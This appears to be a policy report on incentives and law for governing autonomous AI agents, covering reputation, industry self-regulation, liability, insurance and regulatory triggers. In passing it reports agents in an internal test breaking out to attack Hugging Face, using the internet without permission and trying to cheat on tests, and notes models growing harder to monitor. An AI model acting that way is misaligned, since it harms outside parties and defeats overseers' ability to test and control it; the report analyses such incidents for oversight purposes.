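where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much investors dislike that variation. Suppose that governance lowers a firm's expected profit from $100 million to $80 million but also halves the variation, from 40 to 20. Investors prefer the careful firm only if λ is above 1. Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low in periods of AI hype, which is when firms are also deploying fastest.

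### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders believed that a careful company could make its rivals more careful. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He expects other companies to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its public risk analyses to improve outside scrutiny. His most concrete example is recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press.

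Staff can see what happens inside a company, which makes recruitment a better channel than sales in that respect. They also tend to care about people other than the company's customers. If two hundred researchers would each work for $100,000 a year less at a firm they considered careful, the firm would save $20 million a year, as much as governance costs in the two-firm example. If staff noticed four lapses in five, the required premium would be only 19 even for a firm in a race, with δ at 0.6. These numbers are invented, but top researchers are scarce and well paid, so a frontier developer could plausibly be in this position. The furniture maker could not, because people don't choose jobs there based on its purchasing software.

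Zvi likes the mechanism but suspects that it exaggerates how much safety practices attract staff. Candidates may cite a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rival companies a false idea of what draws people there. He also considers Anthropic's standard far too low, and thinks that Anthropic's race to the top encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, saying that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

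The best recent example in Amodei's favour comes from Alberto, who recounts that OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. No law required this, but OpenAI had just suffered a humiliating failure and had its own reasons to let inspectors in.

Older cases are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resemble Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy. But Dubach warns that all three companies may have been responding to similar regulatory pressure, so Anthropic's example may not have influenced the other two. The dates are consistent with either explanation. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and Google DeepMind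 released its framework days before the summit in Seoul.

Dubach proposes comparing how quickly rivals adopt safety practices with how quickly they catch up in capability. On evidence up to May 2026, he thought capability was spreading faster. He expects safety to remain a constraint on Anthropic's business without becoming a lasting advantage. His test is sensible, but it should count only practices that someone has checked, because a company could copy a rival's safety policy on paper in a week.

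Companies can also copy each other's looser standards. OpenAI adopted its clause on rivals ten months before Anthropic made some of its own commitments depend on competitors. There is no proof that OpenAI's change caused Anthropic's, just as there is no proof of causation in the earlier convergence.

Amodei, the main advocate of the race to the top, doesn't claim that it is sufficient and wants a law as well. In June he concluded that transparency rules were no longer enough and called for mandatory third-party testing, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His September essay says that commercial incentives can drive his own industry into a race to the bottom. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that in November he warned that nobody should trust large technology companies to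 regulate themselves.

### How chemical and nuclear firms policed themselves

Firms in the same industry often share a reputation, which gives them a reason to police one another. The American chemical and nuclear industries each tried this after a disaster, with very different results.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required every member to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. In its early years the programme had no independent audits and no real penalties for members that ignored the codes.

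King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, worked. They followed about 3,600 American plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of that size and type. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than firms that had stayed out. Some companies apparently wanted the reputation that came with membership without spending the money to improve.

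Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every hundred plants. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas emissions were listed in a public federal register but fell on neighbours, who were seldom the company's customers.

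The nuclear industry did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how it worked. The title refers to the risk that one more serious accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry. Teams that included experienced staff from other plants inspected and graded each reactor. The utilities' chief executives then heard the grades at a private meeting, where a bad grade was embarrassing.

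According to the industry's figures, a typical reactor had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation in 1980 and 1.2 in 1990. The improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. INPO's peer pressure was also much more effective once the commission had shown what it could do. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the utility's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

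AI companies may similarly share a reputation. Stanton's report on the November midterms describes voters as "unhappy about AI", which is a problem for every developer. In the two-firm example, both firms govern without a law if each firm's lapses reduce trust enough that both lose 40. The threat of strict legislation could plausibly have that effect.

The comparison does not hold for competition. Most American utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies that recovered their costs through regulated prices, so an operator that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less, and operators had little to gain from skipping safety measures. AI developers compete for the same customers, and no agency with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's powers backs their evaluators.

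### Harm to people who are not customers

Customers will pay for care only up to the amount they would lose from carelessness. If they lose nothing from a lapse, self-interested customers will pay no premium, and the condition for governing fails however visible the lapse is and however far ahead the firm plans. Better certificates do not solve this, because the furniture maker could know exactly how likely its vendor's agents are to attack a stranger and still buy the cheapest agent.

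Outsiders benefit when the same measure protects them and the customer. Suppose that skipping governance costs a firm's customers $10 million a year and outsiders $60 million. Customers would pay a premium of up to $10 million for governance. If δ is 0.9 and the chance that skipping is noticed is one in two, the firm needs a premium of only $5 million, so it governs and protects outsiders too. If the chance is one in ten, the firm needs $26 million, which is more than customers would pay, so it skips governance. The firm then saves $20 million in governance costs, while customers and outsiders lose a total of $70 million.

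Many measures protect only outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so stronger containment would not have improved any product OpenAI was selling at the time. Tomei and colleagues explain that investors' expected return in their formula also leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it, and they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

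Some customers will boycott a company that hurts strangers, and some staff will resign. But they must care enough about the harm to give up a lower price or a higher salary, and the victim must be able to show who was responsible. The victim usually has no business to withdraw, because it never bought anything from the firm, but it can sue.

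## Testing whether liability and insurance can sustain governance

When third parties can win damages, a firm has to pay for harm that its customers could ignore. Suppose the $60 million of yearly external harm in the two-firm example comes from a 1% chance each year that a careless firm's agents cause a $6 billion loss. If the firm has to pay for the whole loss, skipping governance gains it $23 million a year but costs it an expected $60 million. It therefore adopts governance whatever its rival does, without an official telling it how.

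The Harvard economist Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares the two main rules that courts use. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Let x be the firm's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The total cost to society is

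x + p(x)h

A strictly liable firm bears this whole sum, so it chooses the x that minimizes the sum. A firm under the negligence rule chooses the same x if the court requires exactly that much care, because it would be liable if it spent less and would gain nothing by spending more.

Negligence is harder to apply to AI agents because a court has to decide how much care was worth taking. Nobody has settled how closely a firm should watch a thousand agents, so judges will make mistakes, and a firm that can't predict them may overspend on precautions. Negligence also does little to limit how many agents a firm runs. Suppose governance cuts the yearly chance of the $6 billion loss to 0.1% instead of zero. A careful firm would still cause $6 million of expected harm a year without paying for it, and running ten times as many agents could raise that to $60 million. Strict liability would charge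 the firm for this harm. Shavell adds that the same gap appears wherever courts struggle to judge the conduct at all, as in research and development. That example is relevant to AI because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

### Who knows the risk

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether the firm or a public authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for all the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. It concludes that existing law is broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

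Firms usually know more than officials about their own agents, which favours liability. Under liability, the furniture maker can choose a spending cap, whereas a clumsy rule might require human approval.

But liability deters a firm only from risks it believes in. With $6 billion at stake, the firm will pay for governance only if it puts the yearly chance of the loss above about 0.38%. A manager who has never seen such an accident could easily guess 0.1%, which makes the expected cost $6 million a year, and skip governance in good faith. An agency that collects incident reports from every firm may estimate a rare danger better than any one of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's leaders did not understand the warning signs, even though the company knew far more about its agents than any regulator did.

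### Whether the firm can pay

A firm that cannot pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. If a careless firm has only $1 billion that a court can reach, a $6 billion loss costs it $1 billion. At a 1% annual risk, its expected cost is $10 million a year, which is less than the $23 million a year that precautions would cost, so it skips them. Deterrence requires at least $2.3 billion in reachable assets, or $4.6 billion if half of all valid claims fail for lack of proof.

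| Assets a court can reach | Expected yearly cost if every valid claim succeeds, $ millions | If half succeed, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 5 |
| $2.3 billion | 23 | 11.5 |
| $4.6 billion | 46 | 23 |
| $6 billion | 60 | 30 |

Liability can even make competition harder for careful firms, because it may not make their poorer competitors careful too. Suppose Firm A has $6 billion and Firm B has $1 billion. Firm A adopts governance because skipping it would cost the firm 60. Firm B skips governance, takes A's customers, and earns 93 after expected damages of 10, while A earns 53.

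The largest developers can pay for most accidents. But a major incident could still overwhelm them, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Journal that the biggest companies are accumulating potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell cover for such liabilities, so they have a reason to estimate high. A start-up that sells agents built on another company's model would run out of assets much sooner.

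Shavell lists four responses to the problem. The law can hold a richer party liable for harm caused by a poorer party if the richer one has some control over the poorer one. For example, it could hold a developer liable for harm caused by a deployer. The law can also bar firms without enough assets from dangerous work, regulate safety directly, or threaten managers with prosecution.

### Whether victims can prove their case

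A victim has to show who caused the harm and, under negligence, what the firm did wrong. Both are hard to prove when several firms' agents interact. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this a "problem of many hands". Suppose a supplier's sales agent misleads the furniture maker's purchasing agent, which then sends a third company's confidential prices to a fourth. Each firm can plausibly blame another. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* warns that responsibility is also split among the developer, the company that runs its tests and the deployer, and advises firms to settle by contract who pays. Such contracts help the firms, but a victim who is not party to them still has to find out whom to sue.

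If firms that cause harm sometimes avoid paying, courts can raise the damages for those they hold liable. Shavell's formula multiplies the harm by 1/q, where q is the chance that a firm which caused harm has to pay. If one valid claim in three succeeds, a firm able to pay the full $6 billion faces an expected cost of only 20 and skips the precaution. Tripling the damages restores the expected cost to 60, but only for a firm with $18 billion. It makes no difference to a firm with $1 billion, which already couldn't pay the original $6 billion.

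Some harms are too small to sue over. Shavell describes a case in which a precaution costs a hundredth of the harm it would certainly prevent, but a lawsuit costs more than the harm. No victim sues, so the firm never takes the precaution. An AI agent that overcharges 100,000 people by $20 each does $2 million of damage, but no customer would hire a lawyer over $20. A class action can combine these claims if someone notices the pattern.

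### What each system costs to run

Shavell (2012) shows that negligence has a built-in advantage over regulation in enforcement cost, because courts examine a firm's conduct only after harm, while regulators check firms whether or not anything has gone wrong. This also lets a court examine one firm in much more detail than an inspector could examine all of them.

Each liability case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. That is a serious objection to liability where accidents keep happening, but a weaker one where the threat of a lawsuit prevents them. In terms of administrative cost, liability is therefore better suited to rare harms, provided the firm can pay for them. But the rarest harms from autonomous systems may also be the largest, and the firm may be unable to pay for those.

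### What insurance adds

An insurer can replace a firm's 1% chance of ruin with an annual premium. If the insurer can see whether a firm governs, it charges a careless firm about $60 million for full cover and a careful one very little. The firm then has the same reason to govern as if it had $6 billion of its own. The insurer can also inspect the firm before selling it a policy and make particular controls a condition of paying claims.

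If the insurer can't tell the two firms apart, it has to charge them the same. A fully insured firm then loses nothing when its agents cause an accident, so it skips governance and keeps the 23. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell explains that insurers who cannot observe care usually sell only partial cover, so that the client still bears some of the loss.

A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy enough insurance. The firm with $1 billion would pay a premium of 60 for full cover, but its expected loss from an accident without insurance is only 10, because most of the premium would cover harm to others that the firm could not pay for itself.

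Tomei and colleagues extend this reasoning into a wider programme they call market governance. Insurers price risk, auditors measure it, large customers include safety terms in their purchasing standards, and investors examine a company's risks before funding it. All four groups need comparable information about AI systems, which standardised disclosures would provide. Governments can help by requiring disclosure, subsidising new markets or setting standards.

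Tomei and colleagues' best example of insurance changing behaviour comes from commercial property. When premiums rose in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Tomei and colleagues see cyber insurance as a closer precedent for AI, because insurers raise prices or refuse cover when a company's security is poor.

Property is an unusually favourable case because the owner loses the building if the roof fails, and insurers have long records of storms. An AI developer's worst accidents may harm strangers rather than the developer, and insurers have very few past claims to study. Sasha Romanosky of RAND, a research organisation, says in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) that the AI industry itself is still discovering how its agents work and which controls it needs to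 contain them.

Insurers face a harder problem when many deployers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will see more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500. If all the deployers use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. It would need fifty times the reserves required to pay twenty claims. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds could spread such losses. Investors in these bonds earn interest and lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Someone would still have to estimate the chance of the disaster to set the interest rate.

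### The market for AI cover in 2026

The insurance on sale covers only a tiny share of the possible losses. Munich Re insures companies against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. At a 1% annual risk of a full payout, a fair premium for that policy is about $500,000 a year, so even waiving the whole premium for good governance would not offset a $23 million gain from skipping governance. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

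| Company | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Sells cover for errors by AI models, up to $50 million |
| Armilla AI and AXA XL | Sell cover for specific AI risks, such as false outputs and poor performance |
| QBE | Treats a conventional cyber incident as covered even if AI led to it |
| Beazley and MSIG | Are reviewing how their cyber policies apply to agents |
| Berkley | Has an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability |
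| AIG and Chubb | May use standard exclusions for generative AI, if they choose |

The standard exclusions come from Verisk, which writes policy forms that many American insurers use. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes generative AI from a company's general liability cover for physical injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. The second removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes only injury and damage from products and finished work. Verisk is considering further exclusions for agents, but the existing wording may already apply to many of them because most agents run on generative models.

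Nobody knows yet how many insurers will apply these exclusions. State regulators are unlikely to block the exclusions. According to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, regulators have approved more than 41% of such filings and rejected fewer than 1%. Brokers may resist more. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers it will advise clients to switch insurers if theirs excludes AI.

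Most cover is currently silent, meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times. Silent cover is bad for governance because the insurer has not priced the risk or asked about it.

It also leads to disputes. Cyber policies usually pay after a security event such as a break-in, but if the furniture maker's agent uses its own valid account to pay a fraudster, there is no unauthorised access. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, finds that a company in Hugging Face's position could probably claim on its own cyber policy, because the typical wording does not depend on who or what broke in. The company that ran the agents has a weaker claim. Its professional liability policy generally requires someone to allege a wrongful act by the company, and an agent's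 disobedience may not be enough. Many policies also exclude deliberate acts, which raises the question of whether an agent's intentions count as its owner's.

How an insurer counts events can matter as much as any exclusion. Suppose 700 agents carry out an attack, each doing $100,000 of damage, and the policy pays up to $50 million per event after the client has paid the first $1 million. The insurer pays the full $50 million if the attack counts as one event, but nothing if it counts as 700, because the damage from each is below $1 million.

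Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish supervised AI from systems that run with little or no human intervention. It recommends asking whether a named person is responsible for each system, what stops an agent from reaching other data, and what the company's written policy forbids. Before covering a model, some specialist insurers already run simulations to see how often it fails, which amounts to an audit. These tests could make premiums depend on governance, but the policies they currently apply to are too small to change a large firm's decision.

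David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. If staff report a safety problem internally and executives ignore it, an insurer might refuse to cover those executives when shareholders sue. That would give them a strong personal reason to fix the problem, though it might also lead them to discourage anyone from writing it down.

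### Proposals for stricter liability

The most developed proposal addresses losses too large for any firm or insurer to pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts or legislatures should apply strict liability to the development of advanced AI, require developers to carry insurance, and allow punitive damages for uninsurable risk. Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would award them when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a catastrophe.

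Suppose the firm with $1 billion also has a 20% chance each year of a small break-in that does $10 million of harm. Ordinary damages for both risks cost it an expected $12 million a year, so it still skips governance. The part of the $6 billion loss that the firm could never pay amounts to an expected $50 million a year. A court could charge the firm for that part by adding $250 million to the damages for each small break-in, since these happen once every five years on average. The firm's expected cost would then rise to $62 million a year, and it would adopt governance.

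American courts would probably reduce the award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and this one is twenty-five times. If the award were cut to nine times, the firm would pay $90 million on top of each $10 million, its expected cost would be $30 million, and it would still govern. The 1% is a harder problem, because a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, with each side paying experts to give a different figure.

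Compulsory insurance would stop judgment-proof firms from undercutting solvent ones. In the example, requiring $2.3 billion of cover would be enough if the insurer could tell a careful firm from a careless one. If it couldn't, both would pay the same premium. The firm would still lose its own $1 billion to the uninsured part of a $6 billion loss, but that expected cost of 10 is too small to stop it from skipping precautions. Requiring cover for the full $6 billion would remove even that deterrent. At Munich Re's limit, $2.3 billion of cover would also require 46 separate policies.

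American nuclear operators show how an industry can cover losses that exceed one company's insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator has to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to watch the others, because it would have to help pay for their carelessness. The Act also limits the industry's liability to roughly that total, so the public carries the risk of losses above it.

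Some people in the AI industry have called for a government backstop too. If the government paid for everything above $1 billion and charged nothing for it, every developer would be in the same position as the firm that can pay only $1 billion.

### The law in late 2026

The EU has made it easier for individuals to sue over software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product need not prove negligence. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Makers may still escape liability if scientific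 knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for agents that misbehave in ways no test revealed.

Companies such as Hugging Face cannot claim under the directive, and neither can anyone whose damaged data was used only for professional purposes. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped companies and individuals prove negligence claims over AI. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims excluded from the first directive therefore depend on the national law of each member state.

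American liability law comes mostly from the states and their courts. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

No leading American case has yet decided who pays when an AI agent harms a stranger, but three come close. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue the maker of screening software, on the theory that the maker acted as the employers' agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot after her son's suicide, and in 2025 the court allowed her product liability claims to proceed. The parties later settled. In *Benavides v. Tesla*,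 a Tesla on Autopilot hit two strangers standing beside a parked car and killed one of them. The driver had taken his eyes off the road, but a Florida jury still held Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

The crash happened in April 2019 and the verdict came in August 2025. A six-year delay weakens the threat of liability considerably. If a firm gives next year's profit a weight of 0.9, as before, an expected cost of 60 that arrives six years late counts as 32, which is still more than the gain of 23. For a firm in a race, with a weight of 0.6, the same cost counts as about 3.

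California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could produce the first major ruling on autonomous agents. But because the state brought the case, the ruling may do little to settle what a private victim has to prove. The federal hacking statute lets victims sue only over intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. American courts usually reject negligence claims by strangers for purely financial losses, so a business that lost a week's sales because an agent disabled somebody else's servers might recover nothing.

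### Which harms liability reaches

Liability is strongest when the victim can identify the firm, the loss is worth suing over, and the firm or its insurer can pay.

| Harm | How far liability reaches it |
|---|---|
| A warehouse robot injures a visitor | Well: the injury is plain, the machine has an owner, and ordinary insurance often covers it |
| Agents break into a company that keeps good records | Fairly well: the victim can trace the attack but may have to prove negligence |
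| An agent overcharges 100,000 people by $20 each | Poorly, unless someone brings a class action |
| Several firms' agents together leak a stranger's data | Poorly: the stranger may never learn whose agent was at fault |
| A firm with $1 billion causes a $6 billion loss | Up to a sixth of the loss |
| An accident kills thousands of people and bankrupts the developer | Barely: most victims' families would go unpaid |

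A modest law could improve some of these results without imposing full governance standards. If every deployer had to keep logs that its agents could not edit, and produce them in court, more victims could prove who harmed them. Compulsory insurance could cover harm caused by the start-up with few assets, once insurers can measure the risk. Neither measure would deter a firm from risking a loss larger than a court could collect, so for such risks the law would have to require precautions before an accident happens.

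## Designing the standard: whom it binds, what triggers it and what it requires

A legislator who wants to require precautions must decide which systems the law covers, what firms must do about them, and whether the duty falls on the developer, the deployer or both. The trigger, the condition that brings a firm under the law, needs particular care because firms will look for the cheapest way to avoid meeting it.

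A good trigger is one that firms can avoid only by becoming less dangerous. Suppose the law covers purchasing agents that place more than a hundred orders a day without human approval. The furniture maker can escape it by having its purchasing manager approve each day's orders with a single click, without reading them, which makes nobody safer. If the law instead covers agents whose payment accounts let them spend more than $10,000 a day, the company can escape by lowering its agent's cap to $9,900, but this also limits how much the agent can lose.

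### Why autonomy makes a poor trigger

A standard could apply once a system reaches a set level of autonomy, such as Feng and colleagues' level 4, at which a person approves only exceptions. Their scale is useful for describing systems but would be hard to enforce as a legal threshold.

Autonomy depends on how a deployer sets up a system, so a developer can't know in advance whether its model will run at level 2 or level 5. The level can also change during a task. A programmer who switches Claude Code from manual approval to auto mode gives it much more autonomy. A law based on the highest level a system could reach would cover nearly every agent on sale, while one based on the level in use would require inspectors to track settings that change throughout the day.

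Counting unsupervised actions doesn't help much. An order for oak might be one action, or nine if the count includes every request for a quote and every message to a supplier, and firms would choose whichever count suited them.

Human approval can also provide little oversight. The human testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. A firm that added approvals just to stay below a legal threshold would have even less reason to ensure that reviewers were careful.

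Access is easier to check because an inspector can examine an agent's credentials to see how much money it can spend, which records it can delete and whether it can run programs on other companies' computers. The inspector should also count anything the agent could reach by ignoring its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used the internet without permission, so a trigger based only on permission would have missed them.

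An access trigger still misses some harm, since an agent with nothing but an email account can defraud people. It also suits deployers better than developers, because a developer usually sells its model before anyone decides what the model may access.

### Triggers for developers

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is a common trigger for developers. A standard approximation is

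C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it just above a threshold of 10²⁵. The developer knows this figure before training starts, and an official can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

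A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated quickly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, and developers could do it without the law applying to them. A compute threshold also doesn't count improvements made after training, such as better tools or longer reasoning. And a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, which may give it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends that regulators use compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

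A revenue threshold is easy to check and automatically exempts small firms. But it would miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing, even if that laboratory is training the most dangerous model in the industry. A threshold based on annual research spending would cover it. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal law, uses this measure to decide which developers must disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks. Legislators would have to count spending across a whole corporate group, or a company could stay under the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries.

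A law can also cover particular fields of use, as the EU's AI Act does for hiring and other sensitive areas. This concentrates the burden where people already know that mistakes are serious. It works less well for a general agent that can both screen job applicants and order furniture parts, and it would not have covered OpenAI's internal test.

A trigger based on capability tracks the danger most closely. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's case for national rules based on what models can do. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's chief executive also prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he proposes no values and would have a qualified agency set them.

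Capability is difficult to use as a trigger because somebody has to measure it, and the result depends on how hard they try. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks with basic tools and 60% with better ones. If the law applies at 50%, a developer can stay outside it by testing with the basic tools. The test also comes late, because the model may already have spent weeks acting on its own in training.

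| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cheapest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Agents that formally act alone | Agents whose reviewers approve everything | Add approvals that nobody reads |
| Access | Agents that can spend, delete or break in | Harm through ordinary messages | Reduce the agent's access |
| Training compute | Large new models | Efficient small models and later improvements | Train a small model on a large one's answers |
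| Revenue | Established sellers | Rich laboratories with nothing on sale | Move the model to a separate company |
| Research spending | Large laboratories, with or without sales | Cheap copies of their models | Split the research among companies |
| Field of use | Uses already known to be sensitive | General agents and internal tests | Describe the product as something else |
| Capability | Dangerous abilities, whatever they cost to build | Abilities that tests fail to bring out | Test with little effort |

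These triggers work better together. Compute and research spending can determine which developers must test their models, since both are known early. The test results can then determine what else those developers must do, while a deployer's duties depend on the access it gives its agents.

### Prescribing controls, outcomes or a process

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three types of rule, each of which a legislator could apply to the furniture maker's purchasing agent. A prescriptive rule might require a person to approve every payment above $500. An outcome rule might allow no more than one fraudulent payment in 10,000 and leave the company to decide how to achieve that. A management rule would require the company to work out how its agent could cause harm, choose controls, test them, keep records and revise the plan when something goes wrong.

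One argument is that prescriptive rules suit industries where firms are much alike, outcome rules suit harms that officials can measure, and management rules suit cases where firms differ and harm is hard to measure. Most autonomous AI falls into the last category, because a purchasing agent and a laboratory's hacking test need very different controls.

Outcome rules don't work for rare disasters. A firm with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, so a clean record is weak evidence that the firm is safe. If outcome rules did work for rare disasters, they would be the most attractive option, because firms could change their methods as the technology changed.

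Regulators can measure outcomes in tests instead. For example, they could require that agents' attempts to break out of a sealed test environment succeed less than once in a thousand tries. A developer would need about 3,000 attempts without an escape to show this with 95% confidence, which is feasible for software. But the agents may behave differently in a test, or try to cheat on it, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

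OpenAI has instead suggested basing the first capability threshold mainly on how well people can follow what a model is doing (its monitorability), because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. This is sensible, since a regulator who can't follow a model's behaviour can't trust its other test results either. The threshold would still need a number, which OpenAI has not given.

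Management rules have a decent record in other fields. American meat and seafood processors must identify where contamination could enter their food, set limits at those points, check that the limits are met and keep records. Several American states required factories to make plans for reducing toxic chemicals. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) found that factories under these laws cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere.

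But a firm can write a good plan and ignore it. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". A management rule therefore needs somebody to check whether the plan is good and whether the firm follows it.

Management rules survive technical change best, because the firm has to revise its controls when the system changes. Prescriptions usually age worst, but some controls make sense whichever model a deployer uses. It should keep logs that its agents can't edit, be able to stop an agent at once, and cap what the agent can spend. These measures also cost little, so a legislator can reasonably prescribe them and leave most other controls to the firm's own plan.

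### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Field-of-use and access triggers mostly put the burden on deployers. This can backfire, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They model a developer that builds a general AI system and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first chooses how safe to make the system, the deployer can then make it safer, and the two share the revenue from the final product.

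A simple case with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Let s be the safety of the final product and d the part that the developer contributes, so that the deployer contributes s − d. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the firms share equally, and each firm's cost is the square of its own contribution:

Developer's profit = s − d²

Deployer's profit = s − (s − d)²

Without a law, each firm contributes 0.5, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 0.75.

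Now suppose the law requires the deployer to bring the final product's safety to 0.8, below the 1.0 that the market already provides. The developer can then contribute nothing and leave all the work to the deployer. The deployer spends 0.64 to reach the minimum and keeps a profit of 0.16, which is better than leaving the market. The developer earns 0.80 instead of 0.75. Safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, although both firms obey the law.

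| Minimum safety the law requires | Developer contributes | Deployer contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from the deployer | 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 from the deployer | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
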